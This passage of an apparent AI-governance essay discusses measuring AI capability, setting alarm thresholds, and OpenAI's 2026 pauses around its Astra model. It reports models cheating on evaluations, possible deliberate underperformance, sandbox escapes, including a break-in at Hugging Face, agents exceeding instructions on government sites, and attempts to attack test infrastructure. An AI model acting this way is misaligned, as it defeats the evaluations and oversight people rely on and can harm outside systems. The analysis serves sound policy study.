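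The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single value, which is a problem for an alarm set to go off at a particular value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original METR paper, highlights a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. If the measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, a model measured at 167 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from 73 to 384 hours, a range that covers nearly nine months of progress at the current pace.

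### The same model with different scores

A model's score depends on the software around it, the instructions it is given, and how much computing power it is allowed to use. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a harder successor to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. If governments had agreed to act when a model reached 90%, they could now disagree about whether Astra had reached it.

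METR saw a smaller version of this when it moved its tests to new software. On identical tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The differences for GPT-4o and o3 were statistically significant, and METR took them as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the software and instructions used to run them.

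A standard setup is fairer for comparing models or following a trend. A setup with software adapted to the model is more informative for judging danger, because an attacker will also adapt the software. An agreement that relies on a score should specify which setup counts, and probably who may build it.

### High scores that do not carry over to real work

Each of METR's tasks has clear instructions and a program that can mark the answer, and someone has confirmed that a person can do it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they were improving about as fast on both. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

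METR's November update added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for automated AI research because choosing what to study is much of a researcher's job.

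*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmarks implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict.

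The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam converted scores from an index that merges many benchmarks, so the larger figures aren't METR's own measurements. Some real requests may be impossible, while METR removes impossible tasks. If the companies count the hours their own experts would need, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap. Even so, it would be unwise to infer from a 27-hour horizon that AI can take over three days of a researcher's work.

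This error matters more for some dangers than for others. A lot of hacking resembles a benchmark, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't. High scores on hacking tests are therefore better evidence of real-world ability than high scores on research tests.

Some high scores come from cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that automated monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating on tasks in many cases. Testers who miss such cheating will overestimate what the model can do.

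### Low scores that hide an ability

A model may score below its real ability because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it unsuitable tools or stopped it too soon. METR tries to avoid this by adjusting its setup on a small practice set before the main test and checking afterwards whether the model had enough computing budget. But users may still find a way to get better results from the model months after its release.

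A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. More ordinary testing doesn't help much, because the model can underperform on the extra tests too. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning, and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything might have made the results misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence.

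This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on the model's reasoning fairly reflecting how it reached its answers, and on the company answering truthfully. METR expected that applying the approach to more capable models would take considerable further work.

### Why evaluations end in "cannot rule out"

Developers often say that they can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but they rarely announce that one has. OpenAI said this about Astra in August 2026, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached Critical. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer show that the model couldn't significantly help people make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could.

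Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult even with an honest model and a good setup. If a model fails all 30 of its attempts to break into a computer system, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, since a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts in about one test out of 20. An attacker might let the model try a thousand times, so even a much lower success rate could matter. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to that system and setup.

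Showing that a model has a dangerous ability can be just as hard. One successful break-in proves that it can break into one system, but OpenAI's definition refers to many well-protected ones. No one can ethically run the real experiment for biological weapons, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory work. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

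Sometimes the threshold falls within the measurement's margin of error. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which is Anthropic's own threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same METR findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The range is consistent with both claims.

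A fire-alarm milestone needs a moment that everyone can identify, and a measurement that gradually crosses a threshold over several months doesn't provide one. The first announcement of "cannot rule out" has a date, and it comes early. It doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, just as a fire bell doesn't prove that there is a fire, but the lack of proof would matter less if governments and companies agreed in advance to treat the announcement as the signal.

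The weakness of a "cannot rule out" threshold is that the result depends on who does the testing. A careful company will reach that conclusion sooner than a careless one with an identical model, so the alarm would go off first at the companies that need it least. Common tests run by an outside body would reduce this problem, provided that body has access to the models.

### Who can see the signal

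METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so its 27-hour figure reflects only what is publicly available. Companies usually keep their most capable models internal for weeks or months before release, and they never release some of them. METR also needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation and doesn't have the staff to test every notable model.

METR does sometimes get inside access to AI companies. It has probed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, and it saw confidential evidence when it studied research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted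 evidence.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That could be true, because the best evidence that a company has found a faster way to improve AI may well be a description of its method. Naam nonetheless calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects to double the pace of progress.

Outsiders have to estimate the speed-up indirectly. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, reasoned that AI must be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI hasn't sped up, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Software improvements depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra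 raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The two figures agree surprisingly well, but neither is reliable. Cotra admits the true value could be substantially higher or lower, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

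Government institutes have similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the developers. Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that governments should evaluate models continuously while companies use them internally, and should interview or survey technical staff. METR depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them. But it also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

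### What companies have to report

The main legal duties come from the EU's AI Act and from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | What the company reports | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's training has passed 10²⁵ calculations, or will | European Commission | Within two weeks |
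| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California | Its safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The public | The model report by the time of release |
| California | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
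| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | Safety incidents | State government | Within 72 hours |

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has a legal right to test a model even if its developer objects. The British and American institutes have no such right.

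Officials can receive the EU AI Act's notice about computing power before training starts, but they learn little from it about what the model can do. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so companies and regulators could disagree about whether it covers models that a company only uses itself.

California's regular summaries are aimed at those models, but three months between summaries is a long time when horizons double every 3.6 months. The law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so they could alert a state official but can't create common knowledge. None of these laws clearly requires a company to tell the public immediately that an unreleased model has reached a danger threshold, so OpenAI's announcement about Astra was largely voluntary.

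Employees may therefore be the public's quickest source of information. California forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, not to journalists.

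European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, for contractors as well as employees, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. Whistleblowers may also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco who sees an alarming test result would have to find out which of these rules applies before deciding where to report it.

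## How strong and how early a signal must be

A signal can justify action long before it proves that a danger is real, provided that the losses from acting are small compared with the loss it might prevent. The signal also has to come early enough for the action to work. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for how strong a signal must be, and working out how early it must come takes only a little more arithmetic.

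### The probability that justifies acting

Roulston and Smith (2004) assign costs to the fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who spend an hour running to help the shepherd boy lose $60 of work, at $10 an hour each. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

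Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to work by Ångström in 1922. It assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which is too optimistic for AI. Suppose instead that a measure costs *C* and averts a share *e* of a loss *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. People who do nothing can expect to lose *pL*. People who act can expect to lose *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is better when

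*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If *C* is 1, *L* is 20 and *e* is 0.5, the bar is 10%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.

It takes stronger evidence to justify a weak measure than a good one. If the measure averted only a tenth of the loss, the bar would rise to 50%. This makes waiting risky, because many measures get weaker with delay. Suppose people wait for better evidence and *p* rises from 30% to 40%, but meanwhile the model spreads and *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. They had a clear case for acting at first, but they no longer do, because *p* is now below the 50% bar.

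### How much a signal should change people's minds

Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, and they have an alarm that goes off for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous. The alarm would go off for 40 of those and for 95 of the 950 safe ones. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30%.

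The alarm changes the decision because it raises the probability from 5%, which is below the 10% threshold for acting, to 30%, which is well above it. People should act even though about 70% of these alarms are false.

| Change to the example | Probability after the alarm | Bar | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| The starting probability is 1% | 7.5% | 10% | No |
| The alarm goes off for 40% of safe models | 9.5% | 10% | No, narrowly |
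| The alarm catches only 40% of dangerous models | 17% | 10% | Yes |
| The measure averts a tenth of the loss | 30% | 50% | No |
| The measure costs five times as much | 30% | 50% | No |
| The loss is ten times as large | 30% | 1% | Yes, even without an alarm |

The strength of an alarm is the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate, which is 8 in the original example. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19. An alarm needs a ratio of only about 2.1 to raise the probability of danger from 5% to a 10% threshold, but it needs a ratio of 11 if the probability starts at 1%.

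In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning to work out how much safety tests can establish. Suppose an unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model does so half as often. If a model answers all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known safety test, harmlessly, the odds that it is unacceptable should fall by only 23%. A 5% probability would become 3.9%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same result would cut the odds by about 93%.

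Kaur finds that making a test better at distinguishing acceptable models from unacceptable ones usually helps more than making it longer. For example, one failure by a team that could break 90% of unacceptable models but only 10% of acceptable ones is better evidence of safety than five failures by a team that could break 90% and 85%, respectively.

If the alarm in the example stays quiet, the probability of danger falls from 5% to about 1%, and this reassurance can be harmful. The University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions* describes a model, by Florian Diekert and colleagues, of people who exploit a resource with an unknown tipping point, such as a fish stock. An early-warning system makes them more cautious at first. But if no warning comes, they may take bigger risks, and the total risk of a collapse can end up higher than without the system. An AI developer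 whose model passes a danger test might likewise treat the result as permission to speed up.

### How early the alarm has to sound

If capability doubles every *d* months and a response takes *R* months, capability will double *R*/*d* times before the response is ready. For the response to be ready when capability reaches a dangerous level *D*, the alarm must sound at

*D* × 2^(−*R*/*d*)

With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and a response that takes a year, that is about a tenth of the dangerous level.

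Nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous, but suppose it is 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for a person. Starting from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, public models would reach that level in about 19 months. To leave 12 months for a response, the alarm would have to go off at about 100 hours, which is less than seven months away. To leave 18 months, it would have to go off at about 31 hours, which is less than a month away.

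| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 305 hours, about two years away | 99 hours, under seven months away | 10 hours, already passed |
| 18 months | 168 hours, about 18 months away | 31 hours, under a month away | 1 hour, already passed |
| 24 months | 93 hours, about a year away | 10 hours, already passed | 6 minutes, already passed |

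The seven-month column uses the older trend, and the last column uses a hypothetical rate of progress twice as fast as today's. Progress could speed up that much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, though METR is significantly uncertain about that estimate.

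Critics of benchmarks would instead move the dates later. If time horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than benchmarks imply, as Naam calculated for OpenAI, the 27-hour frontier is really about 50 minutes. At the same doubling time, every date in the middle column would be about 18 months later.

Clymer and colleagues thought most safety practices would take over two years, so response times of a year or more are not necessarily pessimistic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that has to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. Without new safety research, the developer's final model would be about 57 times too risky, so the research has to halve the risk nearly six times. In the main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes about 17 months in total.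 The scenario relies on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

An alarm also needs a margin for measurement error. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, AI takes 13 months to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top. The true horizon could be 5.5 times the estimate, at the top of the interval, so an alarm meant for a true horizon of 100 hours should go off at a measured 18 hours. Any delay between a company training a model and outsiders measuring it also shortens the lead time.

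### Do people stop listening?

An alarm that sounds this early will often be false. People may learn to ignore it, though the evidence from weather warnings is mixed.

About 74% of American tornado warnings over one five-year period were false alarms, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). They telephoned 804 people shortly after storms or warnings in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, which supports the fable of the boy who cried wolf. But most people thought false alarms were rare where they lived, and these impressions had no clear effect on their behaviour. The researchers urge caution about the result, and their response rate was only 11%. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no link between a county's false alarms and people's behaviour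 in the southeastern United States, and thought fears of public complacency might be overblown.

Counties differ in many ways besides their false alarms, so an experiment is more convincing. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment in which people in Britain decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. One group got false alarms in nearly half of the first nine rounds, while a group with accurate forecasts got them in about one in eight. The false alarms made people pay less when a warning came, but this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast. People who had experienced missed alarms paid more, whether or not they got a warning.

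False alarms probably do less harm if people understand why the alarm went off. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. In 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated before a forecast ocean swell that did little damage, and some media asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, write that false alarms generally don't stop people responding as long as they understand the basis for the warning. They recommend public reviews after each event, because successful precautions can look like overreaction. This would be a serious problem for a pause in AI development, since nobody could see the catastrophe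 it prevented.

Warnings can also become political. When a cyclone approached New Zealand in April 2026, one mayor refused to declare an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about emergencies. Explaining the forecast better might not have helped much.

If false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, the threshold for issuing one should be higher than the cost-loss rule implies. Roulston and Smith work out a simple case in which forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who heed warnings equals the probability at which forecasters issue them. Even if acting costs almost nothing, forecasters should then wait until they are about 58% sure. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the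 threshold reduces expected losses by less than 5%. AI is probably closer to that case, so the cry-wolf effect is a poor reason for waiting until the danger is almost certain.

### The cost of stopping

Unnecessary action also causes a direct loss. Of every 1,000 models in the earlier example, the alarm wrongly flags 95 and misses ten dangerous ones. Each false alarm wastes 1 and each miss forgoes a net saving of 9, so the total losses are 95 and 90. These are almost the same, although false alarms are more than nine times as common. People seem to find this kind of comparison hard. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked laboratory participants what they would pay for various warning signals. The answers best fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses as the same thing.

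The losses from a long AI slowdown could be large. Gan considers a cautious policy in which a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path about a year late. Its customers lose 13% of the value they would have got over five years, including all of the value from the first two years, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, a shorter delay is enough and the loss is about 4%.

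This looks like an excellent trade-off, but it depends heavily on the 75%, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 1% would think customers were losing years of useful services, perhaps including medical research, for very little reduction in risk.

### Waiting for a better test

Sometimes people can find out more before deciding whether to act. After the alarm in the example, acting at once has an expected net gain of about 2.0. Suppose a conclusive test will be ready in a month. Waiting for it and acting only if the danger is real has an expected gain of about 2.7, because no one acts on a false alarm. But a real danger might do its damage before the test is ready. If the chance of that exceeds about 26%, acting at once is better.

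A reversible step that sacrifices little can reduce the risk of waiting, as when OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI could have resumed the work within weeks, whereas it couldn't have recalled a model it had already given away.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formalizes this argument. People learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, but development is hard to undo, so restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves dangerous. The paper nonetheless concludes that a 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. The paper came out in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens the point about harm, though people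 arguably learned a lot from it too.

Even a pause can't be fully reversed, because competitors keep any gains they make during it. Gan uses an estimate that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. On that estimate, a pause of a few weeks would use up little of the lead.

### One alarm or several levels

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thresholds draw sharp lines across risks that mostly vary continuously. One alternative is several levels of alarm, each with a stronger response than the last. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requirements such as registering large AI projects with the government often have no substantial downside, whereas limits on how companies deploy models need careful cost-benefit analysis. Under the cost-loss rule, registration needs very little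 evidence because its *C* is tiny.

The table gives an example with a loss of 20. Each level includes the measures above it in the table.

| Response | Total cost | Share of loss averted | Bar if this is the only option | Bar for moving up from the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and report large projects | 0.01 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Also prepare and rehearse a halt | 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 9% |
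| Also restrict the most capable models | 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 13% |
| Halt development | 4 | 80% | 25% | 32% |

If the danger has a probability of 30%, a halt is better than doing nothing, since the threshold for that is 25%. But restricting the most capable models is better still, because the extra protection from a halt doesn't yet outweigh its extra drawbacks. A government with only one big alarm would have to either overreact or do nothing.

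Signals can also add up. If a second alarm as good as the first went off, and its errors were unrelated to the first alarm's, the probability would rise from 30% to 77%, which is easily enough for a halt. Two tests that the same company runs on the same model would probably share some errors, so the increase would be smaller.

The main advantage of a single loud alarm is that it gives groups that are waiting for each other the same moment to act. With four levels, people can argue about whether they have reached the third, and each new level may come to seem normal. A reasonable compromise is to use the lower levels for measures a government or company can take alone, and to keep one well-known level for measures that only work if everyone takes them together.

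### Objections to the calculation

The 5%, 80% and 10% in the example can only be guesses. Weather forecasters can count how many of their warnings came true, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. This is a serious problem, although a decision needs less precision than it might seem to. With an alarm of strength 8 and a bar of 10%, anybody whose starting estimate was above 1.4% should act once the alarm sounds. People who started at 2% and 9% should therefore both act, even though they disagree a lot about AI.

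Planners can also prepare for several futures without agreeing on their odds. The Dutch government's flood-protection programme tracks sea level, how often its storm barriers close, and how much sand its beaches need. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise* describes how such signals let officials take near-term steps while keeping long-term options open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that regulators may need to tighten AI safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, long before anyone can estimate the probability of harm precisely.

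Extreme losses create a different problem. If *L* were two million instead of 20, the bar would be one in a million, and people should act whether or not any alarm had sounded. By that logic, the possibility of human extinction could justify almost any measure on almost no evidence.

But a measure might also cause a catastrophe, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. Let *k* be the probability that it does. If both catastrophes are equally bad and so large that ordinary costs hardly matter, people should act when *pe* > *k*. After the alarm in the example, *pe* is about 15%, so the measure is worthwhile unless *k* is higher than that. Evidence therefore matters again, though *k* may be as hard to estimate as *p*.

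Another way around the problem is to limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project proposes this, with the example of a 1% monthly cap for each company. The aim is then to find the cheapest way to stay within the limit. This avoids putting a price on extinction, but someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over whose losses count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in whether they would rather accept unnecessary scrutiny of safe systems or too little scrutiny of dangerous ones. Suppose the total loss from a disaster would be ten times the loss from a pause, and a company would bear all of the loss from a pause but only a tenth of the loss from a disaster. The company would then pause only if it was certain that disaster would otherwise follow. Someone who gains nothing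 from AI might want a pause at the slightest sign of danger, while a patient hoping AI will discover a drug might want development to continue.

Roulston and Smith observe that any yes-or-no warning hides assumptions about the costs its recipients face. They would have forecasters publish probabilities instead, so that everyone can apply their own threshold for acting. This works well for weather, where each household can decide whether to take shelter, but less well for AI, where one company's decision to continue exposes everyone else to the risk. Society therefore needs a common threshold for the most dangerous projects, and the company that would pay for a pause is badly placed to choose it.

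## Tying a response to a milestone

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if AI reaches a stated threshold. The people who make it do most of their arguing before the alarm goes off. A useful commitment needs a trigger, a test for the trigger, a required measure, someone who decides and someone who checks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers all of these. The table shows its rule for the Critical level of hacking ability, which the company had to apply to Astra in 2026.

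| Part | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the Critical threshold |
| Test | Automated tests with warning scores fixed beforehand, followed if necessary by "deep dives" with experts or outside testers |
| Required measure | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards that are good enough for the Critical level |
| Who decides | A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends, top management accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees |
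| Who checks | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and they are available, and employees, who can report suspected breaches |

### Why promise in advance?

If a milestone has no agreed response, people start arguing about the response only once the milestone is reached, which is a bad time to decide. By then, the developer has a valuable model, a launch date, impatient investors and competitors close behind. The same managers could have discussed the question a year earlier with no money at stake.

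A promise to respond when a milestone is reached also lets people agree on a plan while they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. A manager who thinks dangerous models are decades away can sign it as easily as one who expects them next year, since neither has to stop anything today.

The main weakness of promising to act at a milestone is that someone who signs because they never expect the milestone to be reached has a strong reason to reopen the question when it is. A promise can also become an excuse for doing nothing until then, even if the evidence already justifies a less demanding measure.

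OpenAI's rule postponed the hardest part, which was specifying security standards for the Critical level. In April 2025 the company had described standards for High but not for Critical, and the halt was to last until it had specified them. Read literally, the rule let OpenAI end the halt just by writing those standards. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

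The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. This is reasonable for one company, but if every developer had such a rule, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

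### From company policies to Seoul

Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023. The company said it would pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk was High or lower after safeguards.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI said that day that the commitments matched steps it had already taken, so signing required fairly little change from companies that had already taken such steps.

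The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and no inspector checked whether companies kept them. OpenAI reported its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), before the next summit, in Paris. But the commitments did make it normal for leading developers to have a framework, which outsiders could hold them to.

### Astra, from notice to release

OpenAI had stopped some work before Astra came near the threshold. Right after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

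The Astra notice came on August 7. The night before, after a few days of tests, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It immediately isolated test environments more strictly and better protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

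The pause was much narrower than the halt in the framework, because it covered only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. But "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model has reached Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI must start work on safeguards when a model merely seems likely to cross a threshold, and must add extra controls during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed its rules on August 7, when it started before it had proof.

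On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

OpenAI also described a smaller if-then commitment with a deadline. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Unlike the halt at Critical, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

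Constantin reported that such monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped in July because, according to Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general problem for commitments triggered by a capability, because people who underestimate a model will also tend not to test or watch it closely.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a public test of attack-writing. OpenAI suspected that material from that test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

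In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has further filters behind them. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks along with opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

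Because both conclusions came out together, the public never saw a period in which Astra was officially Critical and OpenAI had halted its development. A generous explanation is that OpenAI had used the previous 25 days to prepare the safeguards, so it had already met the condition for ending a halt. A less generous one is that OpenAI controlled the date of the finding and had no reason to announce it before it was ready to release the model.

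Astra was on the market by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned its launch as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had said that access for advanced security work would go first to a small group of testers and later to other defenders. Demand was high enough that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At most five weeks passed between the first notice and the release, far less than the two years or more that Clymer and colleagues had allowed for most safety practices.

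### The September pause

On September 20 a research model in training gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from it. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection.

OpenAI's monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is about five times the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set itself in August. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* attributes the pause to this incident and reports that the company's kill switch failed.

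The public first heard of the pause in a confusing way, hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to pause again as AI developed.

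During the pause, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

None of this depended on a capability threshold. The September incident was a fairly small warning shot, yet it stopped more of OpenAI's frontier work than the notice that a model might have reached the top of the company's danger scale. One likely reason is that people can repair something specific after an incident, whereas a high score on a hacking test shows only that something bad could happen, not what would make it safe to continue.

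The condition for restarting was also vague. Only OpenAI could say whether it was confident, so outsiders could see that the pause had ended but could not check whether ending it was justified.

### Safety cases and a faster switch

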